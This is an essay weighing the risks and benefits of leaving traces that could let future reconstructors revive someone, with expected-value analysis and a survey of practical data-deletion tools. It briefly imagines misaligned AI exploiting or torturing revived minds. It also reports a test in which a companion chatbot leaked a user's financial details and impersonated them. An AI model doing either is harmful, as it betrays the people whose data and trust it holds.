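The probabilities stay the same throughout this table, but the bet goes from good to neutral to terrible and then to excellent. Making the torture 100 times longer turns a gain into a loss, but making the good life longer by the same factor more than restores the gain. A digital mind that could suffer for 100,000 years could also be happy for that long, so a pessimist has to explain why the suffering would be more intense than the happiness or would last longer.

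The claim that the pain of a hostile revival could be more intense than the pleasure of a friendly one has some support. Many people would refuse an hour of the worst pain they can imagine even in exchange for a day of the greatest pleasure, and a reconstructor who controls a mind's inputs might produce pains worse than any known so far. But such a reconstructor might also produce unknown pleasures. Hostile revivals would also tend to last longer, because a victim can't leave as a happy person can. However, an exploiter has no reason to keep running a mind that is no longer useful, while a friend has good reason to let a happy one continue.

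The example also shows who gains from deletion. Suppose that someone's deletions halve both probabilities. This moves EV halfway to zero without changing its sign. With the 100,000 years of torture in the table, the person gains the equivalent of 4.5 good years, and with the 1,000 years at −10 they lose 0.45. Deletion that lowers both chances equally therefore helps only people for whom the bet was already bad. (A refusal that only friendly reconstructors respect would not lower both equally.)

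### Does a very long life count in full?

A person might reasonably care less about the distant future of a mind that will have forgotten them. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, work out how much this matters in the hopeful case, in which uploading gives someone an enormously long life. On one view they consider, a future year counts for a person now in proportion to how much of their present psychology is still connected to it. If a fraction *w* of a mind's psychology carries over from each year to the next, then a year *n* years away has a weight of *w*<sup>*n*</sup>. An endless series of years, each with well-being *u*, adds up to

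*u* × *w* / (1 − *w*).

With *w* at 99 per cent, eternity is worth only 99 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss happy lives, but the same calculation applies to miserable ones. Both 1,000 and 100,000 years of torture would count as about 99 years, and EV would be roughly +0.09 in either case. On this view, Story's 500,000 years of tedium are a much smaller threat to the person deciding today than they sound. The later years would still be just as unpleasant for whoever lived through them, so the discount applies to self-interest and not to morality.

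Copying gets around this limit. Gustafsson and Kosonen compare one simulation of a person that runs for four years with two that run for three years each, all equally happy. They argue that the two shorter runs are better for the person. Adding a one-year happy simulation to the four-year one seems no worse. Shortening the longer run by a year and lengthening the shorter one by two then seems better, and this leaves two three-year runs. If this argument is right, well-being adds up across copies, and a thousand tortured copies are a thousand times as bad for the original person as one.

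Gustafsson and Kosonen reject the alternative of treating copying as a lottery in which the person has an equal chance of becoming each copy. On the lottery view, a thousand copies in the same torment are no worse for the original than one. On the additive view, the bet depends heavily on whether hostile reconstructors would make more copies than benevolent ones. A company that profits from digital workers would have an obvious motive to copy them. A friend might be content with one copy, or might reason as Gustafsson and Kosonen do and make many.

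### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

In the thought experiment *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a huge reward. The man doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he assigns to the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people think he should keep his wallet and that something has gone wrong with the calculation.

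Critics make the same complaint about hostile revival. *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* is a forum discussion of whether people could protect themselves with instructions to end their preservation early. One participant considered the torture of revived copies as plausible as fairy tales coming true, and refused to assign it a probability because doing so would mean giving in to the mugger.

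Story's distinction between live and idle possibilities is a partial answer. The only evidence for the mugger's promise is the mugger's word, whereas there is plenty of evidence that people exploit and torture one another when they can. The risk in the invented example, one in 100,000, is also small but not tiny, and people insure against risks of that size.

Ignoring small chances of torture while relying on small chances of paradise would also be inconsistent. Ettinger's argument, like the mugger's offer, combines a small probability with an enormous reward. Someone who treats all very small probabilities as zero should probably ignore both torture and paradise, and then being reconstructable is neither a good bet nor a bad one.

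Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge that their hopeful calculation may seem fanatical, since an unlikely but enormously valuable outcome can dominate it. They reply that people who depart from expected-value reasoning are vulnerable to *money pumps*, sequences of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. This argument is a serious problem for any rule that ignores small probabilities, but it doesn't help anyone find the right probability, which is the greater difficulty with revival.

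It is sensible to check whether the conclusion holds under modest assumptions. It doesn't in the invented example, where being reconstructable is a good bet if the durations are equal and the pain is ten times as intense as the pleasure. It becomes a bad bet only if the torture is much longer or much more intense. But someone who thinks good and hostile revivals are about equally likely can conclude that it is a bad bet without using astronomical figures. Most of the disagreement is about how the two probabilities compare.

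*Survey*, a forum post by a supporter of cryonics, compares two bad outcomes. In one, a well-meaning scientist keeps a revived person in an unpleasant delirium for about 1,000 subjective years while trying to repair them. In the other, a rich sadist gets hold of preserved minds and tortures them for thousands of years. The author guesses that the scientist is 10 times as likely as the sadist, perhaps 100 times, but notes that some people would find the sadist more than 100 times as bad, which would make him the larger worry. The author had thought the gap in likelihood was wider until many female friends described sexual violence they had experienced. This is a reasonable use of evidence, though what happens to living people is a poor guide to how often anyone will be able to reach the dead.

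The formula counts only hostile reconstructors, so it omits the scientist, who means no harm but still leaves her patient trapped. A full calculation would need another term for accidents, and that term could be large if she really is 10 to 100 times as likely as the sadist. It would matter especially for reconstruction from traces, where the reconstructor has to fill in much missing material by trial and error.

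### Why would anyone bother?

A powerful AI that needed workers or test subjects could design new ones that didn't mind the work. One participant in the discussion of worse-than-death outcomes asked why such an AI would revive dead humans instead. An AI indifferent to human values seemed more likely to recycle the frozen brains for their material.

Other participants offered reasons. A future society might revive people to punish them for things that were normal in their lifetimes, such as eating meat. Dictators have gone to great lengths to inflict pain, and a future dictator might control an AI. Somebody has to be the first test subject for revival technology. If human minds turn out to be economically useful, their owners will want to run them. If people could download copies of preserved minds, children learning to program might run them as exercises. The participant who had raised the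 objection conceded that such scenarios were no longer absurd, but did not know how likely they were.

These replies offer motives for hostile revival but don't show that anyone will act on them. Some of the motives are also weaker when a person would be reconstructed from traces rather than from a brain. An employer who wants a capable digital worker would rather scan an expert's brain than rebuild an ordinary person from holiday photos and text messages. Someone seeking to punish a person must care who that person is, so dictators, celebrities and people with bitter enemies face more risk of punishment than ordinary people do.

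The bus driver is not entirely safe, because a reconstructor doesn't have to single anyone out. If reconstruction became cheap, someone could run it on every person in a leaked database, as spammers write to every address they can find. So the objection is a reason to considerably lower our estimate of most people's risk of targeted hostile revival, but it has little bearing on their risk of being revived carelessly in bulk.

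### Would an advanced society be kinder?

A civilisation able to revive the dead would be far ahead of ours technically. Story accepts that it may also be ahead morally, but argues that nobody can know this and that kind people can create traps by mistake. The owners of the virtual world might forbid residents to end their lives, and their reasons might be sound in almost every case but not for a person from the distant past. In *Cryonics for all?*, Thau (2020) argues for policies that promote cryonics, and Story names Thau among the few authors who had already noted that cryonics might lead to a trap.

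Moral progress would also have to reach everyone who could get hold of the technology. The rich sadist in *Survey* lives in a society that may well disapprove of him. Techniques tend to become cheaper, so a hobbyist may later be able to do what only a large institution can do at first. A file that survives for 1,000 years is also exposed to the worst people of all ten centuries, not only to the society that first learns to use it. Still, a kind and powerful society might guard such files, or revive people before anyone else could. The objection is a good reason to think that kind revivals are more likely than cruel ones, but it doesn't show how many times more likely, which we need to know to apply the break-even ratio.

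### The futures in which traces matter

Some people write online partly in the hope that a future AI will bring them back. RobertM (2026), in *Don’t write for LLMs, just record everything*, thinks this would work in very few futures. RobertM expects somebody to build a superintelligent AI within the next few decades. If it is aligned (acts in humanity's interests) and arrives while a person is alive, people will soon stop dying against their will, and nobody will need to rebuild that person from blog posts. If it is misaligned, the posts won't save anyone, and the best outcome RobertM suggests is that the AI might sell people to aliens. Written traces would determine whether someone lives again only if the person dies before an aligned AI arrives and nobody has adequately preserved their brain.

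RobertM discusses hopes of revival, but the same argument also limits the fears. A hostile AI that takes over during a person's lifetime has the living person in its power and doesn't need to reconstruct them from their emails. Revival from traces, whether friendly or hostile, therefore matters mainly to people who die before superintelligence arrives. On RobertM's timetable, it matters much more to the old, the ill and those already dead than to today's children.

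The probabilities of good and hostile revival may not fall by the same amount, though. The good revivals that RobertM considers all require an aligned superintelligence. A hostile revival might require only a human with a strong AI, or a misaligned AI that found some use for the dead. If so, RobertM's reasoning lowers the chance of a good revival more than the chance of a hostile one, which makes the bet worse. This effect would be smaller if an aligned AI also stopped people from carrying out hostile revivals.

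Leaving traces can have benefits that don't depend on revival. In *writing online*, the essayist Gwern says there has never been a more vital time to write, because language models learn from what people publish and can pick up some of a writer's voice and outlook. RobertM doubts that someone who starts publishing now will have much effect. But for people who care about such influence, losing it counts against deletion even if p(good) and p(hostile) are both zero.

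### If the revived person is someone else

In *Writing For The AIs*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) wonders whether a superintelligence could learn enough from a writer's work to bring the writer back. Alexander is unsure that the result would be "really me", since many different people share a style and a set of opinions. Alexander then asks, "Do I even want to be resurrectable?" The post mentions Miguel Acevedo, a science-fiction character whose uploaded mind is endlessly copied and put to work by strangers.

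Doubts about identity lower the stakes of the bet but don't change the sign of EV. If a revival from traces has a one-in-ten chance of being the original person, then from a self-interested point of view both halves of the formula shrink to a tenth. Someone who is certain that survival requires the same living brain can set both halves to zero for data, though not for a frozen brain.

The good and bad halves of the bet may shrink by different amounts if identity depends on accuracy. A benevolent reconstructor would presumably take great care to get the person right, and might not proceed with poor records, while a hostile or careless one might settle for a rough likeness. A good revival would then be more likely than a hostile one to be the original person. This improves the bet for anyone thinking only of themselves, though the rough likeness would suffer just as much.

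### Symmetric and suffering-focused views

The invented example weighs happiness and suffering equally, so ten years at +1 cancel out one year at −10. People with suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, so they can accept every probability in the example and still reach a different conclusion.

In a mild version, suffering counts more by a fixed factor. With 1,000 years on each side and pain at −10, the hope in the example adds 1 to the bet's value and the danger subtracts 0.1. If suffering counts ten times as much, the danger subtracts 1 and the bet is neutral. With any higher factor it is a bad bet, even without longer torture.

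On a stricter version, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. There is then no finite break-even ratio, and any chance of extreme suffering makes the bet a bad one, however likely a good revival is. People who hold this view are especially vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, because no probability is too small to matter to them. They need some way to rule out idle possibilities, as Story does. Even then, they have to compare how much risk of extreme suffering each action carries, since deleting one's records doesn't eliminate the risk.

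Gustafsson and Kosonen mention another asymmetry, on which creating a happy person doesn't make the world better but creating a miserable one makes it worse. Its implications for revival depend on whether the revived person is the original. If she is, a good revival benefits someone who has already existed, and it can count in favour of leaving traces. If she is a new person with the original's memories, her potential suffering counts fully against creating her, but her potential happiness doesn't count in favour. Someone who accepts this asymmetry and also doubts that data can preserve identity has the clearest moral case for deletion, although they would be protecting someone else.

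## Whether refusing revival leaves only hostile revivers

Someone who decides that being reconstructable isn't worth the risk might leave a note asking never to be revived. Turchin thinks this could backfire, because a benevolent reconstructor would obey the note, so anyone who revives the writer anyway is probably hostile. On this argument, a woman who refuses revival because she fears an evil AI "paradoxically only increases her chances" of being revived by one. The argument is hypothetical because it concerns conscious revival.

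### Turchin's numbers

Turchin imagines 1,000,000 possible future timelines. Somebody revives the person in 1,000 of them, and 700 of these revivals are hostile. Turchin divides 700 by 1,000 and puts the risk of hostile revival at 0.7. Dividing 700 by all 1,000,000 timelines gives 0.0007.

To see what the refusal changes, we also need to know what would have happened without it. Suppose that in another 9,000 timelines a benevolent reconstructor would have revived her but obeys her refusal. (This figure is invented.)

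| | Revivals | Hostile revivals | Hostile share of revivals | Hostile share of all timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't refuse | 10,000 | 700 | 7% | 0.07% |
| She refuses | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 0.07% |

Refusing revival makes the relative risk ten times as high but doesn't change the absolute risk, because it adds no hostile revivals. Similarly, if a householder puts up a "no visitors" sign, her friends stay away, so anyone she hears downstairs at night is more likely to be a burglar, but the sign doesn't attract any burglars.

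Refusing may even lower the absolute number of hostile revivals. Some benevolent revivals would go wrong later, for instance if thieves copied the revived mind, or if its kind guardian died and someone worse took over. Neither could happen if nobody carried out the benevolent revival. A refusal could also raise the number slightly, since a spiteful enemy might revive someone because she begged not to be revived. But Turchin's argument doesn't depend on hostile revivers reading the refusal at all.

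### Do futures without a revival count?

The dispute is about which of the two risks a person should act on. In the expected-value formula, remaining dead is an outcome with a value of zero. Turchin leaves out the 999,000 timelines in which nobody revives the person and considers only what she can expect if she wakes up.

Turchin defends this by pointing to odd consequences of caring about one's total share of all timelines. Someone who cared about this share might try to forget things so that her mind would match those of slightly different people in other timelines, and she would count as all of them at once. Turchin also appeals to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality constantly splits into branches. On this view, a person's *measure*, roughly the weight of the branches that contain them, should shrink enormously every second, yet nobody considers this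 when making decisions.

Critics have a good answer to both points. Each new branch has less weight than the present moment, but all the branches that descend from that moment have the same total weight as it did. A person who counts every future that descends from her present self therefore sees no decline. She also has no reason to count lookalikes in timelines that don't descend from her, so she gains nothing by forgetting.

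Relative counting also has odd consequences. Suppose someone will suffer at a level of −5,000 for ten minutes and then die, but can choose to add 10 trillion years at −4,999. Their average moment would be slightly better, so the extra years count as an improvement under a rule based only on averages, even though they make the suffering last about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> times as long. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a similar problem for average utilitarianism, the view that the best population is the one with the highest average well-being.

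The problem also affects shares of timelines. Adding 700 hostile revivals and 400 kind ones to Turchin's 1,000 lowers the relative risk from 70 per cent to about 67, even though it doubles the number of timelines that contain a torturer. One way to remove the paradox is to count each timeline without a revival as neutral. The average then always covers the same million timelines, so it gives the same ranking of choices as the total.

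The figure of 0.7 applies to a woman who wakes up in the distant future and remembers that she refused. She should be frightened, because her refusal is evidence about who revived her. But before she dies, she is deciding what to bring about, and refusing doesn't cause any of the 700 hostile revivals.

Relative risk would be the right guide for someone certain to have further experiences whatever they did. Turchin takes seriously one such possibility, *quantum immortality*, in which people always find themselves in some branch where they survive. If that were true, deterring friendly revivers would leave a person with hostile ones. Unless it or something like it is true, the paradox gives no reason to expect more harm from refusing revival.

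Turchin concludes that a benevolent AI should probably work out what the person would have wanted if she had known the odds, rather than take such a refusal literally. This weakens the paradox, because if benevolent reconstructors override refusals, a refusal doesn't deter them and the hostile share in the example stays at 7 per cent. Turchin's approach also suits only people who refused from fear and would accept relative counting, since someone who has heard the argument and still refuses has already considered the odds.

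Elsewhere, Turchin would let refusals stand. A simulation of the past could replace people who didn't want to be simulated with characters that have no inner life, so that the other inhabitants still had someone to meet. An AI that generates possible minds could skip any mind whose settings include a preference against resurrection. Turchin defers less to people who no longer want to be alive. In extreme cases, the AI might split such a person in two and keep only the half that wants to live, which would override the refusal for part of the person.

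### When a directive costs something and protects nothing

People can refuse revival by deleting their records or by writing a do-not-reconstruct directive. Deletion removes material that reconstructors need, whatever their motives, whereas a directive stops only those who obey it.

Turchin's paradox blurs this difference by treating not signing up for cryonics as another way of refusing revival. If revival requires a preserved brain, cremation stops hostile reconstructors as well as kind ones, and the paradox doesn't arise.

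The table separates careless reconstructors, who don't care whether the reconstruction suffers, from hostile ones, who intend to harm or exploit it. A careless company may obey a rule that a sadist would ignore.

| Reconstructor | Deleting traces | Unconditional directive |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | Makes revival less likely | Prevents revival |
| Careless | Makes revival less likely | Prevents it only if the law or public opinion makes them comply |
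| Hostile | Makes revival less likely, unless a rough likeness will do | Has no effect |

The expected-value formula shows when each defence is worthwhile. Call its two terms B (for benevolent revival) and H (for hostile revival), and subtract a third, C, for careless revival. Without any defence, being reconstructable is then worth

B − C − H.

If deletion lowers all three probabilities by a fraction *d*, it changes this value by

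*d* × (C + H − B),

which is again a gain only if the bet was already bad. If every benevolent reconstructor obeys a directive, and obedient careless ones account for a fraction *q* of C, the directive changes the value by

*q* × C − B.

The result for the directive does not depend on H. However likely or terrible a hostile revival may be, it is no reason to write an unconditional directive, because the directive does nothing to prevent it. The directive protects a person only from careless reconstructors who comply with it, and in exchange she gives up all hope of a good revival. If there are no such reconstructors, she loses B and gains no protection.

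In the earlier invented example of 1,000 good years against 100,000 years of torture, B is 1 and H is 10. If C is 2, the bet is worth −11 without a defence. Deletion that halves every probability improves it to −5.5. A directive that removes three quarters of the careless danger improves it only to −10.5, one that removes half leaves it at −11, and one that removes a quarter worsens it to −11.5.

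This drawback affects only people who would welcome a good revival. For someone who doesn't want to live again even among friends, B is zero or negative, and deterring friendly revivers is part of what they want from a directive. People who want a good revival might avoid some of the drawback by specifying in a conditional directive who may revive them and how.

The calculation is also more favourable to refusal for deadbots, which exist today. A deadbot gives the dead person no new life to enjoy, so someone who forbids one loses nothing like B. Most deadbot builders are relatives or companies, and many of them would obey the refusal.

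A misaligned AI probably wouldn't honor a do-not-reconstruct directive. In *annabelle's shortform*, annabelle worries that as the danger from AI grows, any revival becomes more likely to be the work of a misaligned superintelligence that wants humans for its own purposes, such as trade. Such an AI might ignore every directive even if it bore nobody ill will. One reply was that frozen people are no more likely to be targeted than living ones, since an intact brain should be easier to use than one damaged by freezing. That reply addresses the added risk of being frozen, but it doesn't make a directive more effective.

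A commenter in the same discussion raised the idea of instructing a cryonics company to destroy a client's brain if specified events occur. This would turn a directive into a form of deletion, and it could stop even a hostile AI from reviving the client if staff acted in time. The commenter would not trust the companies to do this without personally knowing a competent employee who had promised to take responsibility.

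If kind reconstructors refuse to work from poor records but hostile ones accept a rough likeness, deletion mostly deters the kind ones, much as a directive does. Turchin's *Back to the Future* describes an extreme case in which an evil AI needs no records. It fills a file with random bits, checks whether they describe a mind, and then looks for the conditions that mind would hate most. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, every possible victim would exist in some branch, so deleting a digital footprint would protect nobody.

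This is a weak argument against deletion. If it takes *n* bits to specify a mind, a random file matches it with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. In the earlier paper on resurrection, Turchin supposes that a simulated mind takes up 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, which would make *n* 8 × 10<sup>15</sup>. He suggests that people might ignore copies with such tiny weights. The random method would also threaten everyone equally, whatever records they left, so it gives no reason to keep or delete them.

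### Would somebody else suffer instead?

Deletion may seem pointless from an impartial point of view. A reconstructor set on causing suffering who can't find one person's records can use someone else's or invent a mind. Deletion would then change who suffers but not how much suffering there is. People who think pain is equally bad whoever feels it would have no moral reason to delete their records, though they would still have a selfish one.

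The objection assumes that the reconstructor doesn't care who the victim is. But a man who wants revenge on his former business partner won't be satisfied by torturing a stranger, so if data deletion stops him from rebuilding the partner, it may prevent the suffering altogether. Extortion is similar, because a criminal who threatens to torture a widow's husband needs something she will accept as her husband.

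Whether deleting one person's data reduces the total number of victims of indiscriminate reconstructors depends on what limits that number. If a company revives everybody in a leaked database and has computing power to spare, each person missing from the database means one fewer victim. If it has records of a billion people but can run only a million minds, it will revive someone else instead. A company that can easily design new minds doesn't need the records at all. If there is a 90 per cent chance that another mind would take a person's place, then, counting everyone's suffering equally, deletion prevents on average only a tenth of the suffering it spares that person.

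The same reasoning applies to good revivals. A kind civilisation that wants more happy people could create new ones, who would need less help to adapt than the resurrected dead. So if minds are completely replaceable, a person's traces make no difference, from an impartial point of view, to either the good or the harm done. Turchin, who wants the dead revived, replies that societies care for the terminally ill even though it would be cheaper to bring healthy children into the world. People have bonds with particular others and obligations to their parents, who had obligations to theirs, and Turchin follows this chain back to everyone who has ever lived.

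That reply also supports deletion. If a daughter has a special reason to bring her mother back, she has at least as strong a reason to keep her mother away from torturers, even if they would then target a stranger instead. A strict impartialist will reject both reasons, but few people are strictly impartial about their families.

### Outnumbering the victims

Turchin's more ambitious answer to hostile revival is for benevolent AIs to create so many happy copies of each victim that the victim can expect to become one of them. If this worked, the paradox would return in a stronger form, because anyone who refused friendly copies would lose their protection against hostile ones. Turchin has defended making his own sideload public on similar grounds, arguing that a person with many happy copies is less likely to be the one in pain. A commenter doubted that most copies would be happy, since people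 currently treat the characters that language models play as toys.

*Back to the Future* describes a case in which an evil AI is torturing someone in a part of reality that no benevolent AI can reach. A benevolent AI creates 1,000 minds that remember the torture up to this instant but whose pain has just stopped. The victim now has 1,001 possible next moments, of which 1,000 are free of pain, so she should be about 99.9 per cent confident of relief. Each time the evil AI computes another painful moment, the benevolent AI creates another 1,000 continuations. Even one new copy per step would be enough, because after ten steps the chance of still being in the torture would be 1 in 1,024. The benevolent AI can't find out who is suffering, so it would have to do this for every possible mind, sharing the work with similar AIs in other universes.

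The plan assumes that everything possible exists somewhere, that evil AIs are far rarer than benevolent ones, and that identity depends on memory and similarity rather than on the continued life of one brain. It also assumes that people should reason as if they had been picked at random from among all their copies, a principle called the *self-sampling assumption*. Turchin points out that if identity does require the same continuing brain, the plan fails, but a hostile AI can't revive the original person either. Because the plan also needs the other assumptions, someone can consistently fear hostile revival without believing the plan would work.

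*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, by the philosopher Adam Elga, argues for part of what Turchin's argument needs. Dr. Evil, safe in a base on the moon, learns that his opponents have made a perfect duplicate of him in a replica of the base and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be 50 per cent confident that he is the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

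To show why the split should be even, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads. Let *a* be Al's confidence, on waking, that he is Al. The toss doesn't affect the duplication, so he gives "heads, and I am Al" a probability of 0.1*a* and "tails, and I am the duplicate" a probability of 0.9(1 − *a*). Suppose he then learns that one of these two is true. Elga compares this with a set-up in which only Al wakes after heads and only the duplicate wakes after tails. Waking up there tells a man nothing about the coin, so his confidence in heads should stay at 10 per cent:

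0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1.

This equation holds only if *a* is one half.

Other philosophers reject the argument. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles of this kind usually confuse uncertainty with risk, since having no idea which copy one is differs from knowing that the chances are equal. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga makes the same mistake as contestants in the Monty Hall problem who stay with their first door, when switching would double their chance of winning. The equation shows that the argument depends heavily on the comparison with the second set-up. For any value of *a* other than one half, what Al learns should change his confidence in heads, so people who doubt the even split can reasonably doubt the comparison.

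Even if Elga is right, the principle covers only people in the same possible world who can't tell their situations apart. Turchin's original plan came closer to meeting this condition, because the benevolent AI would first create 1,000 copies of the victim in agony and then relieve them. But that would have multiplied the moments of agony by about 1,000. In the revised plan, the copies begin when the pain has stopped, so the victim can tell her situation from theirs, because anyone still in pain knows she is with the torturer. The revised plan relies on a further principle, that a person has an equal chance of becoming each of her successors. Gustafsson and Kosonen reject this lottery view of copying.

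Readers of *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, a post that presents the original plan, also objected on moral grounds. One called it "an algorithmic trick without ethical value", because the person who suffered has still suffered. In the ten-step example, for instance, the evil AI computes ten painful moments whether or not anyone makes copies, and at the end a victim still remembers all ten. Another reader thought the plan could work only under a strange kind of average utilitarianism that cares about identity. A third said that if they were in agony, happy duplicates would feel like completely different people.

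Turchin replied that the plan gives each victim an immediate way out, a benefit that is missed if we only add up moments of pain. The plan would also add to total happiness, since few moments could be happier than sudden relief from torture. But an AI could also add happiness by creating people who had never been tortured, and one reader argued that linking them to a past victim wouldn't make their happiness more valuable. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* defends *minimalist* views, on which the only positive value is the reduction of bad things. On these views the extra happiness has no weight, so a billion happy copies can't make up for one in torment.

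Turchin also admits that the benevolent side might lose. He takes the fact that most people aren't in agony now as evidence that torturers don't dominate reality, but this is stronger evidence against a world where 99 per cent of observers are tortured than against one where half are. An evil AI that spent a whole universe's resources on a single random victim might prevent her rescue. The rescuers would have to use almost all their resources, and a mistake could create the suffering they meant to prevent. Turchin suggests that a sufferer might reasonably give the plan a 10 to 50 per cent chance of working. He advises against making any AI attempt it before that AI is superintelligent, has proved benevolent and can judge for itself whether the plan is good.

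## Deleting or diluting a person's traces

How to delete a record depends on where it is and who controls it. A phone belongs to its owner, but an email account is on a company's servers, and a saliva sample may be in a laboratory freezer. Some methods of deletion stop working when the person dies. Existing tools and laws can make a deadbot harder to build, but whether they could prevent a conscious revival is conjecture.

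### Phones and computers

Emptying a computer's recycle bin usually removes only the note of where each file is. The contents stay on the disk until the computer writes something else in the same place, and recovery software can often find them. On a magnetic hard disk, the owner can fix this by running a program that overwrites the old contents with zeros or random data. Overwriting is less reliable on the flash memory in phones and newer laptops. Flash cells wear out with use, so the controller sends new data to fresh cells, and the old data may survive in cells that the overwriting program can't reach.

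A better method for flash storage is to destroy the encryption key. Modern phones encrypt everything they store, as do laptops with disk encryption switched on, and the data can't be read without the key. Erasing the phone destroys the key, which takes only a moment and leaves the data unreadable. A 256-bit key has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, so a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all.

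Even a superintelligence couldn't guess such a key, but it might unscramble the data still on the chip by finding a flaw in the cipher or a second copy of the key. Anyone who fears reconstructors centuries from now should therefore have the chip shredded as well.

Encryption can keep protecting a person's data after death without anyone having to act, because a locked device stays locked if nobody else knows the passcode. A four-digit passcode is much weaker than the key it protects, since it allows only 10,000 combinations, and police forces already buy tools that get around the limits on guessing. *From Personal Data to Digital Legacy*, a 2021 study, points out that security mechanisms can unintentionally open or block access to a dead person's data. A man may accidentally lock his wife out of the family photographs, or a woman who wanted nobody to read her diary after her death may have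 left the passcode in a desk drawer.

### Online accounts

Living people can delete most of their online accounts themselves, though companies may take some time to remove the data. After a death, who can do what with an account depends on the company. The table gives the policies of five large companies as *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) describes them.

| Company | What it allows after a death | Limits |
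|---|---|---|
| Google | A close relative or representative can ask it to delete the account or release data | It has to accept the request as valid |
| Apple | A contact chosen by the user can open some of the stored data | The contact needs an access key and a death certificate, and can't see saved passwords |
| Microsoft | A court can order it to open the account | Relatives can't get in without a court order or subpoena |
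| X | Verified relatives or the estate can have the account deactivated | Nobody gets access to the contents |
| Meta | A contact chosen by the user can manage a memorial page or delete the account | The contact can't log in or read messages |

Some companies also let users arrange deletion in advance. Google users can choose a period of inactivity after which the company deletes the account, and Facebook users can choose to have their accounts deleted once the company learns that they have died. The inactivity timer is more dependable because no relative has to report the death, though it could also delete the account of someone who is alive but in prison.

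In most American states, these settings carry more legal weight than a will. Under a widely adopted law on digital assets, a choice made with the platform's own tool comes first, then the person's estate documents, and then the company's terms of service (Peacock, 2025, *When the Dead Text Back*). Someone who wants an account deleted should therefore use the platform's setting and not rely on a will alone. But the law doesn't require companies to offer permanent deletion, and most Americans die without a will, so the terms of service often determine what happens to the account.

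A single account can hold thousands of pages of data. After a 15-year-old girl died in Germany, her parents wanted to know whether she had been suicidal, and Facebook gave them a 14,000-page file of her account data. Turchin guessed that a person's essential memories would fill 10,000 pages. Much of the file was probably repetition, but it came from only one account and a short life. Germany's highest civil court later ruled that the parents could browse the account itself as their daughter could have.

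Chatbot conversations are a newer kind of trace and may be especially revealing, since people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Van Kempen and colleagues ran a small test on ChatGPT and on Replika, a companion chatbot. They gave six accounts invented personal details, including a mock credit card number, then returned a day later posing as a friend of the user, who they said had died. ChatGPT refused to reveal the details or impersonate the user, but indicated that it would delete the history without checking that the user had died. Replika gave out personal and financial information and agreed to impersonate the user. Van Kempen and colleagues call the findings preliminary, and both products have changed since.

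### Data brokers

Data brokers are businesses that collect and sell information about people who never gave it to them directly. California's Delete Act of 2023 required the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, to build a website where residents can ask every registered broker to delete their data with a single request. The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. Previously, people had to contact brokers one by one, and few did, judging by Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*.

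CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains the procedure. Residents enter details such as an email address and phone number, and can add identifiers for their phone, television or car. The platform converts each entry into a hash, a one-way code. Brokers download the hashes, convert their own records in the same way, and look for matches. A broker that finds a match must delete all its data on that person, except exempt data. Brokers repeat this every 45 days and must delete the data again if they re-collect it. If the details match several people, the broker may keep the data but can't sell it.

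More than 550,000 Californians had signed up for DROP by the beginning of October 2026, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). Of these users, 99 per cent had had their data deleted by at least one of the roughly 650 registered brokers, and 70 per cent by 100 or more. These are good results for a new system, though its users make up less than 2 per cent of the state's population. Brokers can also keep information that came from public records or directly from the person.

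A broker that fails to process deletion requests faces a fine of $200 a day for each consumer, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. Ignoring requests from 1,000 people for 30 days could cost $6 million. Only the state can enforce this, because the Act gives individuals no right to sue, according to DWT's *Ctrl-Alt-Delete* (2023).

It's best to sign up for DROP while alive. According to CalPrivacy's *Help with DROP*, anyone who files a request for somebody else needs that person's permission and must verify that they live in California. The guidance doesn't explain how an executor could meet either condition for someone who has died.

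Broker files mostly contain addresses, purchases and movements. These help a reconstructor identify a person and link their other records, but reveal little about how the person thinks. Deleting the files would probably do little to prevent a revival. It could do more to stop companies from building unrequested avatars of the dead, a practice Spitale and Germani fear. *From Legislation to Reality Previewing Automated Delete Requests* describes a requirement that brokers in California now disclose whether they sell data to developers of generative AI.

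### DNA

A genetic test leaves two traces, the sample and the data file the laboratory made from it. Deleting the file doesn't destroy the sample, so a customer has to ask for both to be destroyed. Researchers who have already received the data may keep it. Hospitals and police forces follow their own rules and may be legally required to keep what they hold. After the person's death, an executor would have to persuade each institution separately, and they may not deal with executors at all.

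DNA is probably less dangerous than it seems. Identical twins have almost the same genome but different memories, and each can be tortured without the other feeling anything. A reconstructor with only a person's DNA could at best make something like a twin. DNA would be more useful combined with other records, because it might help an AI rule out some temperaments that fit the person's letters.

Genetic records are also about relatives. *Our Data After Us*, a 2025 report by France's data protection authority (CNIL), uses the example of haemophilia. If a dead woman had the disease, her son has it too, because the gene is on the X chromosome he got from her. European regulators have taken the view that data protection law can cover such a record because it concerns a living person. The son might therefore be able to have it erased in his own right, though he would have no such claim over her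 diary.

### Rights to erasure, before and after death

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets living people require a company to erase their personal data in many circumstances, for instance if they withdraw the consent the company relied on. This right to erasure has exceptions for free expression and some archives, and it doesn't cover purely private activity, such as a niece keeping her uncle's messages.

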